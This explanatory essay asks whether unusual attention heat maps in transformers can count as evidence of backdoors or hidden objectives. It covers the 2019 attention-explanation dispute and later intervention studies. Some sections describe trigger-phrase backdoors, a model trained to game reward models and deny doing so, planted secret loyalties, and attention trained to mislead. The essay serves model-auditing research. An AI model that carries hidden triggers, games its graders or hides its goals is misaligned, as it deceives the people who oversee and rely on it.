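# Can anomalous attention patterns count as evidence of a hidden objective?

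## Attention weights, hidden objectives and what counts as evidence

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and updates those vectors layer by layer. It then uses them to make a prediction, usually of the next token. Attention is the step in each layer that moves information between tokens. It computes a number between 0 and 1, the attention weight, for each pair of tokens. Anyone who can run the model on their own machine can plot these weights as a heat map over the text.

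Attention heat maps are easy to make and view, so they tempt auditors, who check models for behaviour that the developer did not intend or did not disclose. A language model can carry a secret trigger, and researchers have built models with concealed goals to practise finding those goals. Odd attention patterns might reveal a hidden trigger or goal, but that depends partly on what attention weights measure, which is less than a heat map suggests.

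### How one attention head works

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, and current models still use its central step, attention. Each layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and each compute their own set of weights. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce three new vectors, called the query, key and value. Loosely, the match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much the first token draws on the second, and the value is the information it draws.

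To update token $i$, the head takes the dot product of its query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of each token $j$: it multiplies the two vectors component by component and adds up the results. It divides this score by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of components in a key. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

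Exponentials are always positive and the denominator is their total, so the weights for token $i$ add up to 1. If a head can choose between two tokens and their scores are 2.2 and 0, the exponentials are about 9 and 1, and the weights come out at 0.9 and 0.1. The head's output for token $i$ is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Stacking the queries, keys and values into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ gives the usual compact formula, $\text{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$. The dot products are divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to help training. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where learning nearly stops.

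Models that generate text also prevent each token from attending to later ones. They set the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which makes those weights exactly 0 and the heat maps triangular.

BERT-base, a model that reads text instead of generating it, has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each, so a text of 100 tokens produces 144 × 100 × 100, or 1.44 million, attention weights. Anyone who searches that many weights for a strange one will find one.

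### Why a large weight can have a small effect

Suppose an attention head attends to only two tokens, A and B. A has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, so it contributes a vector of length 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the output. B has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5, so it contributes a vector of length 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. B's contribution is more than five times as large as A's, even though A looks far more prominent on a heat map of the attention weights.

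After an attention head sums its weighted values, another matrix transforms the result. This step is linear, so it can be applied before the sum instead, and the output becomes $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the fully transformed vector of token $j$. Because the weight is only one of the two factors in each term, *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposes measuring the length of the whole product, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$.

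Even this product doesn't fully measure the token's effect on the model's answer. Two contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel. The layer adds the result of attention to the current token's existing vector, so a head can put 0.9 of its weight on one token and barely change the total. Later layers may not use the change. It is also unclear what the weight applies to, because above the first layer each token's vector already contains information from its neighbours. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, make the same observation about recurrent networks, an older design in which an attention weight applies to a word in its context, not to the word alone.

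### Faithful and plausible explanations

People who read an attention heat map as an explanation treat the words with the most weight as the reasons for the model's decision. Tutek and Šnajder state the assumption behind this reading, that a word's weight faithfully measures its importance. In 2019, researchers argued at length over whether that assumption holds for text classifiers.

This section uses "faithful" as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) do in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually produced the decision, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can be one without being the other. Their example of the danger is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. The judge would be better off with an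 unfaithful explanation that also sounded wrong.

An auditor who is looking for sabotage runs a similar risk, because high attention on a nonsense phrase will seem to them a very plausible sign of it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Tutek and Šnajder describe a faithful set of attention weights as one that falls mostly on the words a human reader would consider relevant to the task. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, that is a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness. The difference matters for auditing because a model with a secret trigger may base its decision on a word that no human reader would think relevant.

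Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation leaves things out, so on some inputs it will depart from what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think it unproductive to keep refuting methods by counterexample, and would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given model, task or type of input. On that view, attention could be faithful enough in some settings but not in others.

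### Conditional policies and hidden objectives

What the auditor hopes to find also needs pinning down, since "the model has a secret" covers at least two different things.

A model has a conditional policy if it behaves one way when some condition holds in the input and another way otherwise. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, who built a scanner for planted triggers at Microsoft, write it with two branches:

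$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^t_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^b_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with learned parameters $\theta$ gives output $y$ to input $x$. $T$ is the trigger, $p^b$ is the baseline behaviour, and $p^t$ is the target behaviour that the trigger sets off.

A model is backdoored if somebody trained the policy into it with poisoned data. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima, but if the same question begins with the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees that it is Quito. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the planted behaviour appears, and it is close to 1 for a working backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary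 questions can stay the same, so a tester would have to guess the phrase to find the backdoor.

The condition need not be a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a model that produces a Voldemort quotation when the user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. Another model gives politically slanted answers only when the prompt contains both a claimed link to the federal government and a request for a policy position. With conditions like these, there may be no single token for attention to concentrate on.

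The two-branch formula doesn't mention harm or secrecy. Suppose an operator tells a model to answer in Spanish whenever a certain keyword appears. The model has a trigger and two branches, and it will explain the rule to anyone who asks. It may well attend strongly to the keyword, since it has to detect the word somehow.

A hidden objective is a goal that shapes a model's behaviour across situations and that the model does not disclose. It does not need a trigger. For example, a model that always flatters its grader and denies doing so has no separate behaviour for a trigger to activate.

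Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained a model much like this. It tries to please reward models, the automatic graders that score answers during training, by exploiting quirks that such graders are supposed to have. For example, it writes numbers with needless decimal places and recommends films when they aren't wanted. "Objective" describes this behaviour better than a long list of small conditional rules, such as adding decimals to any number, because the behaviour extends to quirks that the model had read about but that this stage of training never rewarded. At first the model revealed its bias when questioned. It stopped only after the researchers trained it against such confessions, and it continued to exploit the quirks as before.

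The "Quartz ledger" model is a useful contrast because it contains a secret but has no goal. Outside the one phrase, it simply answers questions. A secret and a goal can also occur together. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours that models do not disclose when asked directly. Some of these, such as flattery, show up in many replies, while others, such as a secret loyalty to a particular country, may appear only in specific contexts.

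### Four claims an auditor might make

An auditor who holds up a strange heat map could be claiming any of the following:

1. The attention is unusual.
2. The unusual attention causes the behaviour.
3. The behaviour is a conditional policy.
4. The policy serves a goal that the model conceals.

Each of these claims needs a different kind of evidence. To call attention unusual, the auditor needs a measurement and something to compare it with. To call it a cause of the behaviour, the auditor has to intervene on the model and check whether the behaviour changes. The intervention can be ablation (removing or zeroing part of the model), replacing the computed attention weights with counterfactual ones, or activation patching (copying internal values from one run into another). To establish a conditional policy, the auditor can compare outputs with and without the condition, and doesn't need to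 look at attention if they already suspect the right condition. To establish a concealed goal, the auditor needs evidence from many situations and some record of the model's answers to questions about itself.

Some claims on the list can be true while others are false, so establishing one does not establish the next. Each transformer layer also contains a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately. A backdoor could operate mainly through these networks and produce odd attention only as a by-product. The attention would then be unusual and the policy real, but the causal claim would be false. The Spanish-speaking model might satisfy everything on the list except the concealed goal. The flatterer does conceal a goal, but its attention might look entirely ordinary.

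*Forensic science activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for experts in England and Wales, tells them to separate questions about where a trace came from, what somebody did, and whether an offence took place. Matching a trace to its source does not settle how it got there, and a court that confuses these questions may convict the wrong person. The International Society for Forensic Genetics (ISFG) says that a figure for the strength of DNA evidence about whose DNA was found cannot be carried over to the question of what that person did. An auditor who reports strong evidence of anomalous attention patterns as strong evidence of a hidden objective makes the same mistake.

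### The likelihood ratio, and the need for a baseline

The figure in question is usually a likelihood ratio, which says how much more often a signal appears when a hypothesis is true than when it is false. For an attention anomaly and a backdoor:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{anomaly} \mid \text{backdoored})}{P(\text{anomaly} \mid \text{clean})}$$

James Hawthorne points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* that the strength of evidence depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, not on the absolute size of either. If an anomaly appears in 95% of backdoored models and 95% of clean ones, the ratio is 1 and the auditor learns nothing from finding it. A much rarer anomaly, found in 2% of backdoored models and 0.1% of clean ones, has a ratio of 20.

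To find the probability that a hypothesis is true, one needs both the likelihood ratio and the odds before the test. Multiplying the two gives the odds after the test. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2019), in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, give the example of a blood sugar test that is positive in 60% of people with diabetes and 5% of people without it, a ratio of 12. If one person in ten has diabetes, a positive result raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.57. Suppose, for illustration, that an attention test has the same ratio and that one model in a thousand carries a backdoor. A positive result then raises the probability to only about 1.2%, so nearly all the models flagged are clean. Lawyers call the error of ignoring the odds before the test the prosecutor's fallacy.

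The denominator of the ratio depends on a baseline, because a pattern can only be unusual relative to something, and different baselines answer different questions. A comparison with a clean model may pick up every difference between the two models' training, including harmless ones. Comparing the same prompt with and without the trigger is more specific, but it requires knowing the trigger. Inserting any phrase also shifts attention to some extent, because the weights for each token sum to 1 and the phrase's share comes out of what is left for everything else. The auditor should therefore check what a harmless phrase of the same length does, and what the suspect phrase does in a clean model.

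Some tokens normally attract heavy attention. One is the marker that BERT uses to separate two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that it adds little to the output because its large attention weights multiply small vectors. Without a baseline of normal attention, the marker would look like a trigger in every text.

A signal can have a high likelihood ratio without explaining anything. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided, but they help users tell right answers from wrong ones. An attention anomaly could likewise reliably identify backdoored models without revealing how the backdoor operates. Attention could therefore still be useful for detection even if it were proven to be an unfaithful explanation, but its success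 as a detector would not show that it causes the behaviour.

For hidden objectives, it is hard to find the right two groups to compare. A collection of backdoored and clean models gives a ratio for backdoors, but it may not include any model with a concealed goal. The flattering model that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained may offer a closer match, because one version reveals its objective when questioned and a later version does not. An attention pattern found only in the later version could be a sign of concealment, provided that a further round of unrelated training did not also produce it.

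## Swapping attention weights in text classifiers: the 2019 dispute

If an attention heat map shows why a classifier reached its decision, then changing the map should change the decision. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this by overwriting the attention weights of trained text classifiers, and found that the predictions usually barely changed. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reused Jain and Wallace's code and data and argued that the swaps prove less than they seem to. The dispute matters to auditors because overwriting weights is also a direct way to test whether a suspicious attention pattern affects a model's output.

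### The classifiers

Most of the classifiers use a BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that processes a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word, called a hidden state. The network carries information from word to word, so each hidden state also reflects the surrounding words. A single attention step then gives each hidden state a weight, adds up the weighted hidden states, and passes the sum to a final layer that makes the prediction. Because each text has only one set of weights, applied immediately before the prediction, these classifiers are where attention heat maps should be most likely to explain decisions.

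The tasks include judging whether film reviews are positive (IMDB and the shorter Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST), separating business news from world news (AG News), and telling hockey posts from baseball posts (20 Newsgroups). Two more use hospital discharge summaries to determine whether a patient has diabetes (Diabetes) and whether a patient's anaemia is acute or chronic (Anemia).

Jain and Wallace expected attention weights that faithfully explain a prediction to agree with other measures of each word's importance. They also expected that replacing those weights with counterfactual ones would change the prediction. If it doesn't, the counterfactual heat map could be called the explanation just as reasonably as the real one. In one of their examples, a classifier gives a film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the heat map highlights "waste", from the phrase "what a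 waste of time". With another set of weights that highlights "was" instead, the probability is still 0.01.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measure is how much the output responds to a tiny change in the word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. The leave-one-out measure is how far the output moves when the word is deleted. They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

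On IMDB, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with the gradient measure and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. Ignoring ties, 0.37 means the two rankings agree on the order of about 68% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. On 20 Newsgroups the correlations were about 0.1, and the average did not reach 0.5 on any task.

It isn't obvious how high these correlations should be, but the gradient and leave-one-out measures generally agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, attention had a τ of about 0.65 with the gradient measure on both IMDB and 20 Newsgroups. This suggests that the weak agreement comes from the BiLSTM, which mixes information from other words into each hidden state.

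A long review also contains many words that hardly matter, and their nearly arbitrary ranking lowers τ. Jain and Wallace concede this and acknowledge that attention might still agree with the other measures about the top few words. They doubt that noise fully explains the low τ, since it should have lowered the other correlations just as much. Wiegreffe and Pinter found these experiments convincing and criticized the swaps instead.

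### Shuffling the weights and searching for alternatives

In the simplest swap, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times and took the median change in the output. That median was 0.006 for the review above. Every dataset had texts in which one word had a large weight but shuffling barely changed the prediction.

They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost alone:

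$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \hat\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat y(x,\tilde\alpha),\, \hat y(x,\hat\alpha)\big) \le 0.01$$

Here $\hat\alpha$ stands for the classifier's own weights on text $x$ and $\tilde\alpha$ for the alternative weights. TVD (total variation distance) measures the change in the output. With two classes, it equals the change in the probability of either class. JSD (Jensen-Shannon divergence) measures the difference between two sets of weights. It is 0 if they are identical and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) if no word has weight in both. The search adjusted the weights directly and kept the rest of the classifier fixed.

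For many texts, the search found alternative weights that differed from the originals by nearly the maximum possible amount. Weights concentrated on a few words were only slightly harder to replace. The clearest exception was the Diabetes task. When the classifier predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search could not move the weights far without changing the prediction.

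### Why such weights exist

Tutek and Šnajder point out that the final layer of these classifiers is linear, so the score for the whole text is a weighted average of scores for the separate hidden states:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \alpha_i s_i, \qquad P(\text{positive}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{score}}}$$

where $s_i$ is the score that the final layer would give if hidden state $i$ had all the weight.

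Suppose a text has three words with scores of 2.0, 2.0 and 2.05. Any weights that sum to 1 produce an average between 2.0 and 2.05, and so a probability between 0.881 and 0.886. One set of weights could put 0.98 on the first word and 0.01 on each of the others, and another could put 0.98 on the last word and 0.01 on each of the others. Their divergence is 0.63, close to the maximum, but the probabilities differ by only about 0.005.

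Real classifiers can look much like this. Tutek and Šnajder plot an SST sentence in which most hidden states, taken alone, give nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. The BiLSTM has already spread the sentiment information across the hidden states before attention weights them.

Now suppose that one word settles the matter and the scores are −2, −2 and 4. With 0.8 of the weight on the third word and 0.1 on each of the others, the probability is 0.94. With 0.8 on the first word instead, it falls to 0.20. Jain and Wallace suspect that the Diabetes task works this way, because a few words are nearly certain signs of the disease. A summary without those words has low scores throughout, and its weights can go almost anywhere. Tutek and Šnajder found that each of their changes to the attention weights on this task reduced the classifier's F1 to 0. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when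 a classifier misses positive cases or raises false alarms.)

Training can also make the weights matter more. Tutek and Šnajder added a penalty that kept each hidden state close to the vector for its own word. Shuffling the weights then cut F1 on IMDB by 0.433, compared with 0.134 for the ordinary classifier. Without shuffling, the penalised classifier was nearly as good as the ordinary one (0.871 against 0.883). Adding layers seemed to make the weights matter less. In preliminary runs on SST, the damage from shuffling shrank from 0.050 with one BiLSTM layer to 0.007 with three.

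### Objections to the swaps

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that attention weights are not independent of the rest of the model, because the attention layer computes them from the hidden states using parameters trained along with the others. Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights for one text at a time and never showed that any single model would compute the alternatives. Their search also had many possible sets of weights to choose from. An IMDB review has 179 words on average, and the output is a single score. The weights must sum to 1 and produce that score, which leaves 177 independent directions in which they can move without changing the output, as long as none becomes negative.

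The classifier might never produce the alternative heat map, which is a good reply to the claim that this map explains the prediction equally well. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the attention layer may be unlikely to produce the alternative weights. But the swaps also show that the prediction did not depend on the original weights, and that remains true even if the classifier could not have computed any others.

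The search also assumes that a good explanation should be the only one. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention provides an explanation, not *the* explanation. A negative review may contain several phrases that would each justify the verdict. Jain and Wallace had considered this possibility and thought a model should then highlight all the plausible explanations, though they accept that others may settle for a sufficient one. The reply works well when the alternative weights fall on another telling word, but not when they fall on "was".

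Some of the tasks were poor tests because a classifier can do them without learned attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained versions whose attention weights were always equal. Learning the weights raised F1 only from 0.960 to 0.964 on AG News and from 0.934 to 0.942 on 20 Newsgroups, so they dropped both datasets, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The 20 Newsgroups dataset had also produced the weakest correlations among the classification tasks. Learned attention helped more on IMDB (0.879 to 0.902) and most on Diabetes (0.706 to 0.775).

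However, a classifier that could have worked without learned attention may still rely on it. Tutek and Šnajder trained IMDB classifiers normally and made the attention weights equal only afterwards, and F1 fell by 0.100. That is more than four times the loss that Wiegreffe and Pinter found when they trained with equal weights from the start. Wiegreffe and Pinter's baseline shows whether a task requires learned attention, but finding out whether a particular trained model uses it requires intervening on that model.

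The swaps also lacked a baseline for ordinary variation. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight more classifiers that differed from the original only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters. Attention stayed fairly similar across seeds on SST but varied widely on negative Diabetes cases, so the large divergences that Jain and Wallace found on those cases are less impressive than they look.

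### Training a model to attend elsewhere

To meet their own standard, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to predict like the original while attending differently. Training minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $b$ is the original model and $a$ the new one. The first term penalises different predictions. The second rewards different attention, which it measures with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and $\lambda$ sets how much that reward counts.

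The method worked on all four remaining tasks. With a suitable $\lambda$, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the original attention was above 0.4, and F1 stayed within 0.01 of the original. On IMDB, the new model had an F1 of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. These models compute their alternative weights themselves, so the objection that nobody had shown such a model no longer applies.

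But the trained alternatives were less extreme than those from the text-by-text search. In a review that begins "brilliant and moving performances", the search put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained alternative gave several words more than 0.1 each. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention is fairly easy to manipulate, but considerably less easy than the earlier search suggested.

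They then tested whether the alternative weights pick out informative words. They trained a simple network that sees each word without context, and combined its outputs using fixed weights taken from other sources. The network should do well if the weights favor informative words. The table gives its F1 score with each source of weights.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
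|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original classifier's weights beat the ones the simple network learned itself, so they carry information about which words matter. The alternative weights did much worse on three tasks, and worse than equal weights on two of those. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the Anemia exception to its many positive cases and the few telling words in them, which make the original weights hard to replace. The alternative weights also stayed closer to the original there than on the other tasks.

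The weights in the bottom row were pushed harder away from the original weights than in the setting that left F1 intact on every dataset. They diverge from the original weights by about 0.6 on average, and on Diabetes the alternative model's own F1 had already dropped to 0.690. IMDB is a fairer case because the alternative model still scored 0.905 on its own. Its weights guided the simple network to only 0.700.

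Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as a point in favour of ordinary attention, and it is good evidence that normal training tends to put weight on informative words. But an auditor could not have learned from the IMDB alternative's accuracy that its heat maps were poor guides to the text, because it classified reviews as well as the original did. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models whose attention misled people about what the models relied on.

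Tutek and Šnajder are wary of drawing conclusions in either direction from the trained alternatives. A model trained to copy another model's predictions, including its mistakes, will probably pick up similar patterns in the data and therefore similar attention, which could make alternatives look rarer than they are. And without knowing which words are good reasons for a prediction, nobody can tell whether a large divergence in attention reflects a second good explanation or a misleading one.

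### What each side conceded

Jain and Wallace do not treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as the truth about a model, and they say that how strongly attention should correlate with these measures is "admittedly subjective". They draw firm conclusions only about recurrent networks with a few common kinds of attention, and they think other designs might do better.

Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that alternative attention weights exist for some tasks, and wrote that this should give pause to anyone who wants attention to provide the one true, faithful account of a decision. They defended attention mainly as a partial view into the model and a source of plausible explanations. They said earlier work had left largely unanswered whether high attention on certain words leads the model to its prediction.

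### Identifiability: different weights, identical output

The alternative attention weights in the original dispute leave the final prediction almost unchanged. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) found in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that, on a long enough text, different attention weights can give exactly the same output from a transformer's attention head, so the rest of the model's computation is also the same. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely.

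For example, if a head's value vectors have only one component and three tokens have values 1, 2 and 3, weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give an output of 2. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give the same output, although a heat map would show a strong peak on the middle token for the first set and a dip there for the second.

In general, a head attending to $n$ tokens with value vectors of $d_v$ components has at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting its output. The output fixes at most $d_v$ combinations of the weights, and the rule that they sum to 1 fixes one more. In BERT-base $d_v$ is 64, so a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 such directions for each token's weights. Softmax weights are always above zero, so they can generally move at least slightly in each direction.

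There may be very little room for alternative weights, however. Weights near zero can hardly fall further, so a sharply peaked pattern allows less movement than a flat one, and if one token had all the weight there might be no alternative. Auditors tend to find sharp peaks suspicious, so the argument is weakest against the patterns they care about most.

Brunner and colleagues propose subtracting the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output, and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, ordinary attention has a large peak on the marker that separates two passages, but effective attention does not. Kobayashi and colleagues later found that the marker adds little to the output, which fits this result.

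The objection that attention weights cannot be chosen freely applies here too. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) uses a narrower definition, under which alternative weights count only if the head's own computation could produce them. Some alternatives that the algebra allows may not meet that condition.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, defend attention in another way. They modify the subtraction so that the remaining weights still sum to 1, and call the result efficient attention. In the three-token example, both sets of weights reduce to one-third for each token, so the peak had no effect on the output. When they applied this method to the models that Wiegreffe and Pinter had trained to attend elsewhere, the original and alternative weights reduced to nearly the same values, except where the alternative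 had failed to match the original predictions. They conclude that attention does explain predictions once the irrelevant part is removed.

Efficient attention weights can be negative, although Naim and Asher say they never are and that people can therefore still read them as shares. With the same three values, weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 reduce to about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. Irrelevant weight inside the head also cannot account for all of the 2019 results. SST sentences average 19 words and the classifiers' hidden states have at least 128 components, so the weighted sum normally determines the weights. Alternative weights can still give the same prediction because the final layer reduces that sum to a single number, and efficient attention does not rule them out.

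### Similar tests on language models

The 2019 classifiers had one set of attention weights per text, whereas a large language model has one for every token in every head of every layer. Drawing a single heat map therefore requires combining them. *AttnTrace* (2025), which traces a model's output back to parts of its prompt, describes a baseline that averages the weights over all layers, heads and output tokens. Several recent experiments are nevertheless similar to the 2019 tests.

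Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, updated the equal-weights baseline. They trained small transformers with the design of Meta's Llama models, but gave some of them random attention patterns that stayed the same for every text. On the sentiment of Yelp reviews, these models scored 92.56%, compared with 90.55% for standard ones. On a retrieval task, which required returning the partner of one item in a list of pairs, they scored 11.24% and the standard models 100%. Judging sentiment, the subject of two of the main tasks in 2019, evidently doesn't need learned attention but retrieval does, so results from one kind of task are a poor guide to the other.

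Language models whose attention was trained in the usual way also contain heads that hardly respond to the text. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads whose attention varied least from one text to another and replaced their attention weights with a fixed average pattern. In Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, replacing 10% of the heads without further training lowered average accuracy on five tasks by 0.37 percentage points. If an auditor finds a striking pattern in such a head, it probably appears on every text.

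Li and colleagues also varied the timing of the replacement, using a smaller model and 25% of its heads. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose by about 0.7% when they made the replacement around the middle of training and by 8.2% when they made it at the end, too late for the rest of the model to adapt. The gap resembles the one on IMDB between training with equal weights and imposing them afterwards.

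Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, present their work as part of the 2019 dispute. They added a constant to the attention scores of function words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and commas, in every head of four language models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. This raised attention to those tokens by 16–24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller of two Llama models, and got slightly worse in the larger Llama model. In OPT-1.3B, the gains and losses roughly cancelled. The intervention is more natural than overwriting finished weights, because they added the constant before the softmax and later layers react to the change.

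The experiment also changed attention much less than the 2019 searches, which moved nearly all of the weight elsewhere. In OPT-1.3B, the average weight on the chosen tokens rose only from 0.0113 to 0.0131. Dangal and Shakya checked the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, though some of the null results concern distances of 40 or more. They also ran each Llama model with only two random seeds. The experiment shows that average attention can rise modestly without any benefit, but not whether a large shift in one important head would matter.

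### What this means for an auditor reading a heat map

An auditor who finds that a model attends heavily to an odd phrase cannot conclude from the heat map that this attention causes an unwanted behaviour. Large attention weights can have no effect on the output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes the 2019 results as one reason why researchers moved from looking at attention to intervening on it. The auditor can likewise move weight away from the phrase and check whether the behaviour persists.

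If the behaviour disappears, the attention probably contributed to it. As a control, the auditor should make an equally large change around a harmless phrase, because overwriting weights can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the phrase. If the behaviour persists, the phrase may still be responsible, because other words' hidden states may already carry information about it.

Deleting text is easier than swapping attention weights, but it tests only whether the text affects the prediction. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) cites both sides of the dispute, then removes the most-attended sentences of a legal case to see whether the predicted statutes change. If they do, the sentences mattered, but the model may have used them in a way that the attention weights don't reflect.

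An ordinary-looking heat map is not reassuring either, because models can reach the same predictions with very different attention. An auditor who compares a suspect model with a clean one needs to know how much attention varies between clean models that differ only in their random seed. Nobody in the dispute compared models with and without hidden objectives, so its results don't give a likelihood ratio for attention anomalies.

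They do suggest where attention is more likely to be informative. A classifier with a one-word trigger should resemble the Diabetes task, in which a few words determine the answer and changing the attention weights changes it. A hidden objective that shapes many replies may have no such word. It could be more like the sentiment of a long review, where the evidence is spread across the text and the weights can change a lot without affecting the result.

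## Removing attention weights and whole heads

Removing attention weights involves fewer choices than swapping them, because a researcher doesn't have to choose new ones. The 2019 dispute was largely about whether those choices were fair. If a model relies on its attention to a phrase, setting that attention to zero should change the output more than doing the same for another phrase. Researchers have tried this on single weights, whole attention heads and, more recently, selected links between tokens in large language models.

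### Zeroing the highest weight

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed attention weights from trained text classifiers. The classifiers predict a question's topic (Yahoo Answers) or a review's rating (IMDB, Amazon and Yelp), with five or ten classes. The main design applies attention first to the words of each sentence and then to the sentences. Serrano and Smith removed weights only from the second step, where each sentence has one weight. The average text has between 4 and 16 sentences, depending on the dataset.

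They set the highest weight to zero and scaled up the rest to sum to 1 again, so that weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would become 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero in a way that did not occur in training. For comparison, they did the same to another weight chosen at random. The table shows the share of test texts on which each removal changed the predicted class.

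| Dataset | Highest weight removed | Random weight removed | Neither removal changed the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 9% | 2% | 90% |
| IMDB | 14% | 4% | 84% |
| Amazon | 10% | 5% | 87% |
| Yelp | 10% | 3% | 88% |

Removing the highest attention weight changed the decision two to five times as often as removing a random one, so attention does carry information about importance. But on at least 84% of texts, neither removal changed the decision. Repetition is probably part of the reason, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough for the decision. Serrano and Smith still found the result surprising for texts with so few sentences. Even when the highest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, the two removals often shifted the output probabilities by nearly the same amount.

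### Removing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith then removed weights one after another, highest first, until the decision changed. If attention ranks the inputs well, this should take few removals. They compared this order with a random order and with one based on gradients, which measure how fast the probability of the predicted class changes as each weight changes.

Removing weights in order of attention often changed the decision sooner than removing them in random order, but ordering them by gradient usually worked better still. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, which mixes information between neighbouring words or sentences before the attention step, the gradient order changed the decision sooner on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In ten of the 16, the gradient order needed fewer removals on more than half of the texts. Gradients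 were better for choosing a set of weights to remove, but not for choosing a single weight. In 14 of the 24 models, counting those without an encoder, removing the top weight by gradient changed fewer decisions than removing the top weight by attention.

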